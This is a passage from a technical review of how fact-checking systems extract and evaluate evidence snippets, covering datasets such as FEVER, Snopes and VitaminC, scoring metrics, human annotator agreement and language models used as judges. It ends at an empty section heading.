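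Thorne and colleagues checked the marks by having expert annotators search all of Wikipedia for evidence on 1% of the claims, with no suggested time limit. The experts selected 95% of the sentences that ordinary annotators had marked, but those annotators had found only 72% of the sentences the experts selected. For "Akshay Kumar is an actor", one expert added 34 sentences, mostly about individual films. The marks in FEVER are therefore mostly right but incomplete, and a model trained on them is trained to treat some good evidence as irrelevant.

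Baly and colleagues used real claims, many of them about the war in Syria, and Arabic web pages found through Google. Three to five annotators judged whether each page agreed with the claim, disagreed with it, discussed it or was unrelated, regardless of whether the claim or the page was true. Those who chose "agree" or "disagree" also marked the segments that led them to that choice. The researchers kept only annotators who scored above 75% on 50 hidden test pairs. On average, 77% of the annotators for a pair chose the same stance, but there is no corresponding figure for the segments. Only 87 of the 3,042 pages were labelled as disagreeing with the claim.

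The third dataset, from *A Richly Annotated Corpus for Different Tasks in Automated Fact-Checking* (Hanselowski, Stab and colleagues, 2019), contains 16,509 passages that fact-checkers at the website Snopes quoted when checking 6,422 claims. At least six crowd workers labeled the stance of each passage. Although professional fact-checkers had thought these passages worth quoting, about 45% took no explicit side. About 41% supported the claim and 14% refuted it.

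Workers then picked out the sentences that expressed the stance, on average 2.3 per passage. A typical passage had 6.5 sentences. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.7 on the stance of passages but only 0.55 on the choice of sentences. One difficulty was that it is unclear how much of a claim a sentence must cover to count as evidence. For example, the claim that Fox News would shut down for maintenance on 21 January 2013 has one supporting sentence that announces the shutdown and another that gives the date.

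In FEVER, the stance of the evidence determines the verdict, because the dataset treats Wikipedia as reliable. The Snopes passages include quotations from fake news sites, so their stance is weak evidence of whether a claim is true, as it was in the Plant story. The balance of supporting and refuting passages correlates at only 0.16 with the fact-checkers' verdict.

### Training a selector and an entailment model

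A system trained on marked evidence usually has two parts after document retrieval. A selector picks sentences, and an entailment model decides whether they support the claim, refute it or leave it open. The system that won the first FEVER competition is typical. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*, include a description from its developers, a team from the University of North Carolina:

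1. The selector is a neural network that compares the claim with each sentence in the retrieved pages. In training, the marked sentences are positive examples and the others are negative examples.
2. The system joins the selected sentences into one text.
3. The entailment model receives this text and the claim, and outputs one of the three labels. It also receives the selector's scores as an extra input.

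The selector is trained with both supporting and refuting sentences as positive examples, so it learns to find sentences that take a side. The entailment model then determines which side. This differs from ranking by similarity because the negative examples include many sentences that are about the right subject but do not bear on the claim.

Training the entailment model is also difficult because claims labeled "not enough information" have no marked sentences. In their original FEVER system, Thorne and colleagues tried substituting either a random sentence from Wikipedia or a sentence from the page that best matched the claim. The table compares the results on development data.

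| Substitute sentence | Accuracy when given the marked evidence | Accuracy of the full system, with correct evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.00% | 23.53% |
| From the best-matching page | 80.82% | 32.57% |

The first test was easy because the non-evidence examples were random sentences, so almost any sentence on the right topic was evidence. In the full system, the retriever returned many sentences that were on topic but uninformative, and the model misclassified them as support or refutation. It had learned to recognise relevance instead of stance. To learn stance, a model needs training examples that are relevant but take no side.

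Trained selectors also do not always beat word matching. Hanselowski and colleagues compared rankings of sentences from the Snopes passages by precision at rank 5 (the share of the top five sentences that are evidence) and recall at rank 5 (the share of all the evidence that appears in the top five).

| Selector | Precision at rank 5 | Recall at rank 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.296 | 0.529 |
| TF.IDF | 0.627 | 0.601 |
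| Simple trained LSTM | 0.451 | 0.637 |
| Best selector from FEVER | 0.288 | 0.507 |

The FEVER selector did slightly worse than chance. The researchers suspect it has too many parameters for a dataset this size. TF.IDF had the best precision because it returned only the few sentences that shared words with the claim, but it missed sentences that paraphrased the claim. The LSTM could connect pairs such as "price" and "sold", but it failed when a sentence gave a reason for the claim without restating it.

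Baly and colleagues measured what marked evidence could contribute to stance detection. They gave several models different parts of each page. For the memory network, the F1 score on the "disagree" class was:

| Text given to the network | F1 on "disagree" |
|---|---|
| Full page | 15.0 |
| Sentence most similar to the claim | 8.1 |
| Marked segments for "agree" and "disagree"; most similar sentence for other pages | 23.1 |
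| Marked segments for "agree" and "disagree"; full page for other pages | 31.3 |

Choosing the most similar sentence nearly halved the score, while using the marked segments raised it. The other three models showed the same pattern. Baly and colleagues call the last two rows an upper bound, because a working system would have no marked segments for new pages.

The last row may overstate even this upper bound. It uses the same segments for the disagreeing pages as the row above and changes only the pages without a stance, from one sentence to the full text. Yet the "disagree" score rose by 8 points, probably because a short text now indicates that the page takes a side. The comparison between the second and third rows is fairer, and marked evidence still scores 15 points higher there.

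### Scoring the label and the evidence together

A system can output the right label while showing the wrong sentences. The FEVER score addresses this by requiring both. The dataset lists one or more evidence sets for each supported or refuted claim, each a minimal group of sentences that settles it. A system gets 1 point for a claim if

- its label is correct, and
- the correct label is "not enough information", or the sentences it returns include at least one complete evidence set.

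The FEVER score is the share of claims for which a system gives the right label and, where the claim needs evidence, returns all the sentences required. For example, the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA needs two sentences, one that places the riots in Los Angeles County and one that calls it the most populous county. A system that answers "supported" but returns only the first sentence gets no credit.

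In the 2018 competition, the original FEVER system labeled 48.84% of test claims correctly but had a FEVER score of only 27.45%. The winning system labeled 68.21% correctly and had a FEVER score of 64.21%. The much smaller gap between its two results means that it rarely got the label right without also returning a complete evidence set.

The FEVER score gives a system full credit if it returns five sentences and one of them settles the claim, although a reader has to find that sentence among the others. Only 42% of the sentences the winner returned were marked as evidence. For the runner-up, which had a FEVER score of 62.52%, the share was 22%. The score also does not test whether the label depended on the returned sentences, which is a question of faithfulness.

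In another respect, the score is too strict, because annotators did not mark all the valid evidence. After the competition, Thorne and colleagues had volunteers examine the evidence that systems had returned for 618 claims. The volunteers found 308 new evidence sets, and 87 claims labeled "not enough information" that Wikipedia supported or refuted. The organizers had favored claims that many systems got wrong, so the rate of missed evidence across all claims is probably lower.

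### Negation, reported speech and quoted rumours

A model trained on marked evidence learns only the kinds of refutation that evidence contains. Most FEVER annotators struggled to negate a claim other than by adding "not", so the designers changed the interface to highlight the word and discourage its use. Real refutations are more varied. In the Snopes data, the best stance model missed wording such as "the myth originated", "no effect can be observed" and "The short answer is no". The last phrase shares no content words with any claim and is meaningless without the question before it.

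This model, a neural network with hand-made features, had come second in the Fake News Challenge. Of the 240 refuting passages in the Snopes test data, it correctly labeled 80 as refuting, but labeled 86 as supporting and 74 as taking no side. It correctly labeled 72% of the supporting passages.

Reported speech is difficult because a passage can contain negative words about something other than the claim. In one example from Snopes, the claim is that Reuters banned the word "terrorists" for the September 11 attackers. The passage quotes a critic of Reuters who says that anyone who avoids calling the attack a terrorist attack is "not telling the truth". The passage supports the claim because the critic is objecting to the ban, but the model answered "refute". Hanselowski and colleagues blame the low word overlap between the claim and the passage, but the critic's negative words may also have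 contributed.

FEVER is of little use for training systems on such cases. Its guidelines prohibit cautious wording like "it is reported that" in claims, and its three labels have no equivalent of "discuss". A sentence that reports a rumour without endorsing it therefore has to get the same label, "not enough information", as one that doesn't mention the rumour.

A document may also quote a statement and then contradict it. For the claim "Donald Trump supported Emmanuel Macron during the French election", one Snopes passage reports that Trump told Macron "You were my guy". The next sentence reports that Trump, in an interview, had called Macron's opponent Marine Le Pen stronger. The workers judged that the passage refutes the claim. But the first sentence contains five of the claim's nine words and the second only three, so a ranking by word overlap would show the reader the apparent support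 and omit the contradiction.

### Sentences that differ in one number

Comparing snippets that are nearly equal in relevance is the cleanest way to separate stance from relevance. In *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) took such snippets from Wikipedia's revision history. They searched about 200 million revisions for edits that changed a fact, and annotators confirmed 107,056 of these edits. Where possible, the annotators wrote two claims for each edit, one that the old sentence supports and the new one refutes, and one for which the reverse is true. The dataset, VitaminC, also includes sentences that annotators edited to reverse the evidence for FEVER claims.

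For example, one sentence gave sales of Toyota's Prius cars as 4.7 million, or 66.8% of the company's total for the period. An editor updated the figures to 5.264 million and 65.4%. The old sentence supports the claim that Prius sold fewer than 5 million units, representing over 65.5% of sales, and the new one refutes it. The two sentences are almost identical, so any similarity score will be about the same for both. Where possible, the annotators also avoided copying exact figures into the claims, so that a supporting sentence would not share more words with the claim than a refuting one.

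A model trained only on FEVER correctly judged 95% of FEVER claims but 55% of the real Wikipedia revisions. When Schuster and colleagues replaced the evidence for a FEVER claim with a version that reversed its meaning, the model changed its answer in only 56% of cases. After training on both FEVER and the revisions, it changed its answer in 86% of cases, and its accuracy on FEVER fell by less than one point. High accuracy on FEVER was therefore weak evidence that the model could tell support from refutation.

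The edits also help identify which words determine the stance. Schuster and colleagues define these as the smallest set of words whose removal changes the correct label to "not enough information". In the Prius example, they would be among the sales figures. The researchers trained one model to find such words without examples, and another using the words that Wikipedia editors had changed. The second model agreed better with words that people had marked, with an F1 score of 47 compared with 37 for the first. Revision histories can therefore provide some training data for short snippets without hand-marking, although the words it found are still far from what people choose.

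### Support and refutation in 2025 and 2026

Newer language models are much better at this, although their errors are uneven. Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, gave models real claims containing numbers, along with the correct evidence, and asked whether each claim was true or false. They then made true claims false by changing the numbers. For instance, they changed the figure to "six percent" in the claim that US unemployment fell to 3.5% in February 2020.

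OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro recognised 74% of the altered claims as false, but its accuracy varied widely with the type of alteration. It was right in 86% to 93% of cases when the new claim contained a wrong number, a wrong range or a wrong approximate value. It was right in only 39% of cases when the number was inverted, though this test had just 52 claims, and in 17% when "#" symbols replaced the number. The last result is hard to interpret because Aarnes and Setty count a claim with a hidden number as false, while a reader could reasonably call it incomplete.

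GPT-5.4 Pro also accepted only 78% of the original true claims but rejected 95% of the original false ones. Some of its success at spotting altered numbers may therefore come from a general tendency to answer "false".

Ordinary training can make matters worse. Aarnes and Setty trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on unaltered claims with their evidence. It then labelled 96% of the true claims in the test data as true, but only 9% of the altered ones as false. It had apparently learned what true claims look like, but not to compare the numbers. Adding altered claims to the training data raised the 9% to 98%.

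Even that model had not learned to compare numbers in general. On 5,227 VitaminC pairs, where the claim stays the same and a number in the evidence changes, it got both versions right in only 54% of pairs. For example, it classified "$24.9 million" as support for the claim that a film had grossed more than $25 million. It was relying on how close the numbers were, the same confusion of similarity with support that affects snippet rankings.

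Qwen3-8B got both versions right in 84% of pairs without extra training. After training on both altered claims and altered evidence, it reached 97%, and Aarnes and Setty found that it kept its high accuracy on altered claims. A small model can therefore separate support from refutation almost perfectly in single sentences with a decisive number, if its training covers both kinds of change. But these tests supply the right evidence and allow only "true" or "false". A system that searches for its own evidence also has to recognise the many relevant passages that take no side.

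## Adequacy: how annotators judge extracted snippets

No formula measures adequacy directly, so researchers show snippets to human judges and count how many the judges accept as a good reason for the prediction. The results vary greatly with snippet length and with the question the judges answer.

### The 100-case test of the memory network

To test their memory network's snippets, Mohtarami and colleagues randomly sampled 100 claim-document pairs in which the document agreed or disagreed with the claim. They evaluated by hand the top five pieces of text that the network offered as evidence in each document. They did this for the original five-word stretches, for longer snippets that merge neighbouring stretches with similar scores, and for whole sentences that contain at least one extracted stretch. They report this precision at ranks 1 to 5:

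| Snippet | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Rank 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five words | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Merged stretches | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Whole sentence | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

Mohtarami and colleagues attribute the low scores for five-word snippets to the training data, which contain no marked evidence. Some of the phrases they list as useful clearly express a stance, such as "proved a hoax". Others, such as "president in his tweets", give no information about the claim on their own, so the judges probably accepted hints or drew on the rest of the article.

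The paper does not report how many judges there were or how much they agreed, so the results may depend heavily on one person's standards. It also does not report a score for randomly chosen sentences, which can be surprisingly high. Random selection from the Snopes passages, for example, scored 0.296. A news article about a rumour may contain many sentences that a reader would accept, and 0.60 would be unimpressive if random sentences scored 0.50.

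### What "precision" means in these results

The five-word results cannot be precision in the usual sense, the share of correct items among the top k. A precision of 0.35 among the top three snippets means an average of 1.05 correct snippets per document (3 × 0.35), while 0.25 among the top four means 1.00 (4 × 0.25). But adding a fourth snippet cannot reduce the number of correct ones. Rounding does not explain the drop, because even the most favorable unrounded values would give a fall from 1.035 (3 × 0.345) to 1.02 (4 × 0.255).

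The figures therefore seem to describe each position alone, so that 28% of first-ranked snippets were adequate, 32% of second-ranked snippets, and so on. On this reading, the first snippet is no better than the fifth. With 100 documents, the standard error of a proportion p is √(p(1 − p)/100), or about 0.045 for p = 0.28. The 95% interval is about 0.19 to 0.37, which includes the results for all four other positions. The whole-sentence results differ by at most 0.07, and each has a margin of error of about 0.10.

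So the test gives no sign that higher-scoring snippets are more adequate, at least among the top five. A developer who wants to show only one snippet might do as well picking one of the five at random.

In a footnote, Mohtarami and colleagues add that the network had classified 76 of the 100 pairs correctly and had provided "arguably adequate snippets". This is compatible with a precision of only around 0.3 if one good snippet out of five is enough. If the five snippets failed independently, all of them would fail in 0.72 × 0.68 × 0.65 × 0.75 × 0.67 = 16% of documents, and the other 84% would have at least one adequate snippet.

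The footnote does not define adequacy. It is also unclear whether the precision figures include the 24 misclassified pairs and, if so, how the judges treated them. If a document disagrees with a claim but the network predicts "agree" and displays "proved a hoax", the snippet is good evidence of the document's actual stance but does not justify the prediction.

### Why longer snippets score higher

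Expanding a snippet to the whole sentence roughly doubled its chance of being adequate, from an average of 0.31 to 0.58. The improvement came from the surrounding words, which can supply a reason missing from the five-word snippet, and not from the network finding better evidence.

In the giant crab example, the network extracted "biologist has killed off claims", "that a giant crab is" and "a well-doctored hoax" from one sentence, and "conceivable that someone is playing" from another. A strict judge might accept only the first and third, for a precision of 2/4. Expanding the snippets to full sentences leaves two, one in which the biologist dismisses the story and one that suggests someone altered the photo. Both are good reasons to predict "disagree", so precision rises to 2/2, and the useless snippet "that a giant crab is" now counts as part of a correct sentence.

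This improvement requires more reading. The biologist's sentence has 25 words, five times as many as a basic snippet, and the reader has to find the decisive ones. A system that displayed the entire article would almost always include an adequate reason, so precision is comparable only between systems that show similar amounts of text.

People may also simply prefer longer explanations. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), a study of explanations for product recommendations, word count correlated with ratings from both people (0.458) and language models (0.506). The longer explanations may have been better, so this does not show that length alone raises ratings, but it is a good reason to control for length.

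### Matching paragraphs marked in advance

A later study used gold evidence instead of after-the-fact judgments. In *Contrastive Language Adaptation for Cross-Lingual Stance Detection*, Mohtarami, Glass and Nakov (2019) trained a version of the memory network on the English Fake News Challenge data and the Arabic claim-document pairs of Baly and colleagues. Training moved the vectors of English and Arabic pairs closer together if the pairs had the same stance and further apart otherwise. The researchers then ranked the paragraphs of the Arabic documents by CNN score and compared the ranking with the paragraphs that annotators had marked as reasons for the stance.

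The reported precision rises from 40.2% for the first rank to 79.2% for the fifth. At every rank, it is 11 to 16 points higher than for a network without the new training method. But the figures cannot be ordinary precision among the top k, if every rank covers the same documents:

| Rank k | Reported figure | Correct paragraphs per document among the top k | Added by paragraph k |
|---|---|---|---|
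| 1 | 0.402 | 0.402 | 0.402 |
| 2 | 0.559 | 1.118 | 0.716 |
| 3 | 0.660 | 1.980 | 0.862 |
| 4 | 0.727 | 2.908 | 0.928 |
| 5 | 0.792 | 3.960 | 1.052 |

The fifth paragraph would have to add 1.052 correct paragraphs per document, but one paragraph can add at most 1. The figures are also unlikely to describe each position alone, as those of the 2018 test seem to. If they did, the fifth paragraph would be almost twice as likely to be correct as the first, and the ranking would be reversed.

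The paper calls the measure precision, but judging from the numbers, it may instead be the share of documents with at least one marked paragraph among the top k. Recall, the share of all marked paragraphs that appear in the top k, would rise in a similar way.

If the inference is right, the 40.2% at rank 1 is more impressive than the 79.2% at rank 5. Suppose a document has nine paragraphs, the most the network reads, and annotators marked two of them. One paragraph picked at random would be a marked one 22% of the time, while five picked at random would include at least one marked paragraph 83% of the time. If annotators marked only one paragraph, those chances would be 11% and 56%. The paper has no random baseline and does not give the number of marked paragraphs per document.

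The new network ranked evidence better, but its F1 on "disagree", the hardest stance, was 11.6, compared with 15.0 for a network trained only on the Arabic data. Very few of the Arabic documents disagree with their claim, so the difference may be due to chance.

The 40.2% and the 0.60 for whole sentences in the 2018 test measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that the network got worse. In the 2018 test, annotators saw the sentence and judged whether it was acceptable. The 40.2% is based on matches with gold evidence, which require the system to choose the same paragraph as an annotator who had not seen its output. An acceptable paragraph that the annotator did not mark therefore counts as an error.

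### Eleven journalists at the BBC

The most suitable judges of snippets meant to help with fact-checking are people who check facts for a living. In *Automated Fact Checking in the News Room*, Miranda, Nogueira and colleagues (2019) had 11 BBC journalists enter their own claims into a system that searched a collection of news articles. For each claim, the system displayed an overall verdict and three columns of up to five sentences each, labelled as supporting the claim, refuting it or merely related to it. The journalists marked whether each sentence was relevant and which label was correct.

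They tested 67 claims and received 488 sentences, of which the system had classified 30% as supporting, 14% as refuting and 56% as "other".

| Judged by the journalists | Supports | Refutes | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence is relevant | 71% | 69% | 49% | 59% |
| Sentence has the correct label | 48% | 27% | 70% | 58% |
| Overall verdict is correct | 56% | 26% | 31% | 42% |

The paper's introduction swaps the first two totals, giving 58% for relevance and 59% for correct labels. The columns support the table's version. Weighting them by the number of sentences gives 58.4% for relevance (0.30 × 71 + 0.14 × 69 + 0.56 × 49) and 57.4% for correct labels, which is as close to the table's totals as the rounded inputs allow.

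About two thirds of the sentences in the "refutes" column were relevant to the claim, but only 27% refuted it. Even among the relevant sentences, only 39% did. A journalist looking in this column for counter-evidence would mostly find sentences that did not refute the claim, though many would be on topic. These results come from only about 68 sentences, so the margin of error for the 27% is at least 10 points either way.

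Poor retrieval can also inflate the score for correct labels, which was 58%. More than half of the sentences were in the "other" column, and half of those were irrelevant. "Other" is usually the right label for an irrelevant sentence.

The question put to the journalists was also ambiguous. Miranda and colleagues asked for the label that was correct according to the journalist's own research on the subject. For a sentence that repeats a false claim, one journalist might answer "supports" because the sentence backs the claim, while another might hesitate because the claim is wrong. The researchers do not report whether two journalists ever judged the same sentence. The journalists described the system as helpful for fact-checking but not always accurate, and asked for better handling of dates and periods.

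### Ranking explanations instead of accepting or rejecting them

Judges can also compare several explanations of the same verdict, so they don't have to decide how good is good enough. *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) used this design for explanations made of four extracted sentences. The sentences came from PolitiFact fact-checking articles, which average 39 sentences and end with a short justification of the verdict. One model learned only to extract sentences similar to that justification, while a joint model also learned to predict the verdict.

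Three annotators ranked the two extracted explanations and PolitiFact's own justification for 40 claims. They worked separately, did not know where each explanation came from and could give ties. The criteria were

- coverage: the explanation includes every point that matters to the fact-check
- non-redundancy: nothing in it is repeated or irrelevant
- non-contradiction: nothing in it contradicts the claim or the fact-check
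- overall quality.

The table gives the average ranks (lower is better) and the annotators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

| Criterion | PolitiFact's justification | Extraction only | Joint model | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1.48 | 1.89 | 1.68 | 0.26 |
| Non-redundancy | 1.48 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 0.18 |
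| Non-contradiction | 1.45 | 1.40 | 1.48 | −0.10 |
| Overall | 1.58 | 2.03 | 1.90 | 0.32 |

Agreement was poor on every criterion and slightly worse than chance on non-contradiction. One reason is that the annotators used ties very differently. The three ranks for a claim add up to 6 if there are no ties and 3 if all three explanations tie for first place. For coverage, this total averaged 5.45 for the first annotator, 5.74 for the second and 3.97 for the third, who evidently saw little difference between most of the explanations.

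The human rankings also contradict the automatic score. ROUGE, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference text, was slightly higher for the extraction-only model (for single words, 35.7 compared with 35.1), but people preferred the joint model on coverage and overall quality. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the joint model learned to choose sentences that matter to the verdict even if their wording differs from PolitiFact's, a difference that lowers the ROUGE score.

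In a second task, two annotators read an explanation and said whether the claim was true or false, or that they lacked the information to tell. Both gave the correct answer for 40% of PolitiFact's justifications, 30% of the joint model's explanations and 24% of the extraction-only ones. Both found the information insufficient for 6.5%, 19% and 25%, respectively. This task is more demanding than ranking, because an explanation can read well without giving enough information to judge the claim.

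Four years later, Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, repeated the coverage ranking with three PhD students who had experience of fact-checking research. The order was the same, with average ranks of 1.58 for PolitiFact, 1.83 for the joint model and 2.03 for extraction only. Agreement rose only to an alpha of 0.35, and one student ranked the joint model above PolitiFact's professional fact-checkers. Average preferences between systems can therefore be fairly stable even when people often disagree about a particular explanation. This may be enough to support a claim that a system's snippets are generally better, but it is a weak basis for calling any single snippet adequate.

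Low agreement between annotators is common in such tests. *Towards LLM-based Fact Verification on News Claims* (2023) reports alphas of 0.30 to 0.42 for similar criteria. Researchers still use the design, as in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), where 12 participants ranked 120 explanations on five criteria.

People agree more on which verdict evidence supports than on how good the evidence is. For *Ev2R*, Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024) had teams from a fact-checking competition assess the evidence the competing systems had retrieved. They kept a team's answers only if it had judged five control items correctly. Agreement on the verdict that followed from the evidence was 0.73 (alpha). Ratings of how fully the evidence covered the reference evidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, had a standard deviation of 1.1 points between annotators.

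### What annotators have to mark

Some disagreement comes from the instructions. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, compares the questions researchers ask when they collect evidence from people. "Why does this text have this label?" is too open-ended, so researchers ask something more specific, and their choice of question affects what people mark. For film reviews, one project asked for the most important words that would persuade someone to see the film, and another asked for all words that reflect the reviewer's sentiment.

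Instructions for fact-checking are more alike, but they still differ in ways that matter:

| Dataset | What annotators mark |
|---|---|
| FEVER | Sentences that, on their own, give strong reason to believe the claim is true, or stronger reason to believe it is false |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | Minimal sets of sentences from which a reader could reasonably conclude that the claim is true or false |
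| Snopes passages | In a passage that refutes the claim, only the refuting sentences; in one that supports it, only the supporting ones |

Suppose an article about Robert Plant has two consecutive sentences: "The Mirror reported that Plant ripped up an $800 million contract. His publicist called the report rubbish." The second sentence disputes a report without identifying it. An annotator following the FEVER or SciFact instructions should mark both sentences, because the second is not enough on its own. An annotator following the Snopes instructions would probably mark only the second, because the first just repeats the rumour. A system that displays both sentences would then have a precision of 1 under the FEVER and SciFact instructions and 0.5 under the Snopes instructions.

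Tan also doubts that people can always explain their own labels. Someone may know that turning the key starts a car but not know why, and psychologists have found that people often misreport how they reached a judgment. People can also produce explanations for wrong labels. A marked sentence is therefore evidence of what a person finds convincing, which may not be what led them to the label.

### Can language models replace the judges?

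Because human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, researchers increasingly use language models to judge explanations. The models are fairly good at deciding whether a passage supports a statement, but much worse at predicting how people will rate an explanation.

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these comparisons, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on answers with citations from 45 systems. Trained human assessors and GPT-4o each judged whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence. They chose the same label for 56% of 6,742 sentence-passage pairs. Given how often each used the three labels, chance alone would produce about 34% agreement. Cohen's kappa, the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved, is therefore (0.56 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or about 0.33.

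Human error accounts for some of the gap. Thakur and colleagues gave another person 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessor disagreed, to judge from scratch. Where the original assessor had also worked from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o in 51% of cases and with the assessor in 31%. Assessors had sometimes missed support in the middle or at the end of a passage. GPT-4o tended to answer "partial support" when a passage had a similar theme but supported nothing in the sentence.

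Agreement rose to 72% on another set of topics, where assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. The different topics may explain some of the increase, but people are also likely to be drawn towards an answer they have been shown. The same effect may well inflate results such as those in *AuthTrace* (2026), where an annotator reviewed a model's judgments about individual pieces of evidence and agreed with 91% and 88% of them in two tests.

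Newer models come closer to human judgments of support. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three models, including GPT-5.2, agreed with one annotator on 80% to 90% of 102 claims. The study's two annotators agreed with each other on 88% of the claims they both labeled. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), the small open model Qwen3-32B agreed with an annotator on 86% to 90% of sentences from summaries. Both tests used fewer categories than Thakur and colleagues did, which makes agreement easier.

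The direction of the errors varies too. GPT-4o was more generous than the human assessors, but GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the annotator considered supported. GPT-6 Astra was also strict in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), a study of explanations of why images persuade people. A majority of the human judges accepted 238 of the 247 explanations that the model accepted, but also 33 that it rejected. Such a judge is useful for finding explanations that people will accept, at about $0.02 each compared with $0.60 for three human judges, but it would underestimate a system's overall precision.

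Results are worse on questions closer to adequacy. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), language models judged whether passages extracted from human rights cases were sufficient and supported the outcome. Their kappas with a legal expert were mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, which is only fair agreement, and the sample of 30 documents was too small for reliable estimates. The scorers Akhtar and colleagues tested correlated with human ratings of coverage and relevance at about 0.2 to 0.4. Both studies used older models, so newer ones may do better.

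*Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) also found no significant correlation between the ratings of three model judges and those in a user study. However, the best correlations were about 0.5, and their p-values imply only around 12 data points, so this test could easily have missed a real relationship.

Agreement among several models is a poor substitute for comparing them with people. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges ranked the tested settings in the same order, but their scores followed a shared pattern rather than the human consensus. Similarly, Thakur and colleagues found that the open model Llama 3.1 mostly agreed with GPT-4o on the pairs where GPT-4o and the human assessors disagreed.

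How well a model agrees with people also depends on which people. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one model's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. The model's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers' average ratings were reliable, yet the experts' ratings predicted them no better than the model's scores did, so the two groups seem to have valued different things. A model that matches professional fact-checkers may therefore be a bad guide to what ordinary readers find adequate, and vice versa.

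### A checklist for testing adequacy

The following steps would avoid most of the problems in these studies:

- Fix the length of the snippets, and compare them with random sentences, opening sentences and the sentences most similar to the claim, all of about the same length.
- Publish the exact instructions. Ask separately whether a snippet is relevant, which side it takes and whether it is a good reason for the prediction.
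- Ask for the snippet's stance before showing the model's prediction, and hide which system produced the snippet.
- Include some snippets with the wrong prediction attached, to find out whether the judges accept almost anything.
- Have at least two people judge every snippet. Describe who they are, and report their agreement corrected for chance.
- Report results separately for supporting and refuting snippets, and for correct and incorrect predictions.
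- Define precision at rank k, and give the underlying counts. Report the share of documents with at least one adequate snippet as a separate figure.
- Use a large enough sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 0.30 to 0.40, a study needs about 350 documents per system if each system gets its own sample. Calculate margins of error by document, because snippets from the same article are not independent.
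- Before using a language model as a judge, compare it with people who have not seen its answers, on the same kind of snippet. Report how often it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects.

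## Evidential sufficiency: whether the snippet holds enough to settle the claim

A snippet is evidentially sufficient if a careful reader could settle the claim from it without guessing or using outside knowledge. This is stricter than adequacy, because people may accept a snippet that makes a verdict plausible without establishing it. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a claim that the film *Colombiana* came out on 1 October 2001. The evidence sentence gives the date as 1 October 2011. Without the year, the sentence would seem to support the claim but could not settle it.

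Researchers who test faithfulness use "sufficiency" differently, to mean that a model makes the same prediction when it sees only the snippet. A model that answers "false" whenever Robert Plant's name appears would pass that test with a snippet containing only his name.

### Search snippets and full documents

Several fact-checking datasets use the short extracts that search engines show with each result as evidence. In *Give Me More Details*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023) examined whether these snippets are enough to settle a claim. They took 100 claims from XFact, a multilingual collection of claims checked by journalists, and translated them into English. One group of students saw each claim with its correct label and judged whether the snippets and the full web pages were sufficient to determine that label. Another group had to infer the label from the evidence.

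| | Search snippets | Full documents |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient to determine the label | 46% | 82% |
| Label inferred correctly | 40% | 71% |
| Irrelevant material | 37% | 78% |

In the last row, 37% is the share of snippets that contained irrelevant information, and 78% is the share of documents that were not directly related to the claim. The 78% is compatible with the 82% above it, because XFact has about five documents per claim and one good document can be enough.

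Full documents settled far more claims, but they take much longer to read. In an English dataset that Hu and colleagues built in the same way, the average snippet has 37 words and the average document 544. The sufficiency figures may be too high because the first group knew the correct label, and a hint can look decisive to someone who already knows the answer. The second group did somewhat worse than expected from those figures, although XFact has seven labels, including "mostly true" and "partly true", so some of their errors may have been labels close to the correct one.

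Showing the text around a snippet, rather than the whole document, may recover much of what the snippet leaves out. Hu and colleagues found that more than 52% of the sentences that could serve as evidence were in three consecutive paragraphs.

### When the next sentence changes the answer

Hu and colleagues report that a reader who saw only the search snippet would judge one XFact claim about mRNA vaccines, from Arabic social media, to be true. But the claim is false, and the full page reports no deaths in the vaccine trials or in countries that had been vaccinating for more than three months.

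An invented example shows how a snippet can mislead even though every word is accurate. The claim is "This drug halves the risk of death", and an article contains these two sentences:

> In the trial, half as many patients died with the drug as without it. But only three patients died, one with the drug and two without, so the difference may be due to chance.

If the two groups were the same size and the drug had no effect, each of the three deaths would be equally likely to occur in either group. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equally likely outcomes, and in four of them the drug group has no more than one death. A useless drug would therefore produce a result at least this favorable half the time.

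If a system displays only the first sentence, the snippet is true, verbatim and relevant, and it supports the claim. Many judges would accept it as a good reason for the verdict "true", and an evaluator who sees only the snippet can't detect the problem. A better test is to ask people for a verdict after they read the snippet, and again after they read the surrounding text. If the verdict changes, the snippet was misleading. This test would catch the drug example, but not a qualification that appears only in another article.

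### Counter-evidence that does not exist yet

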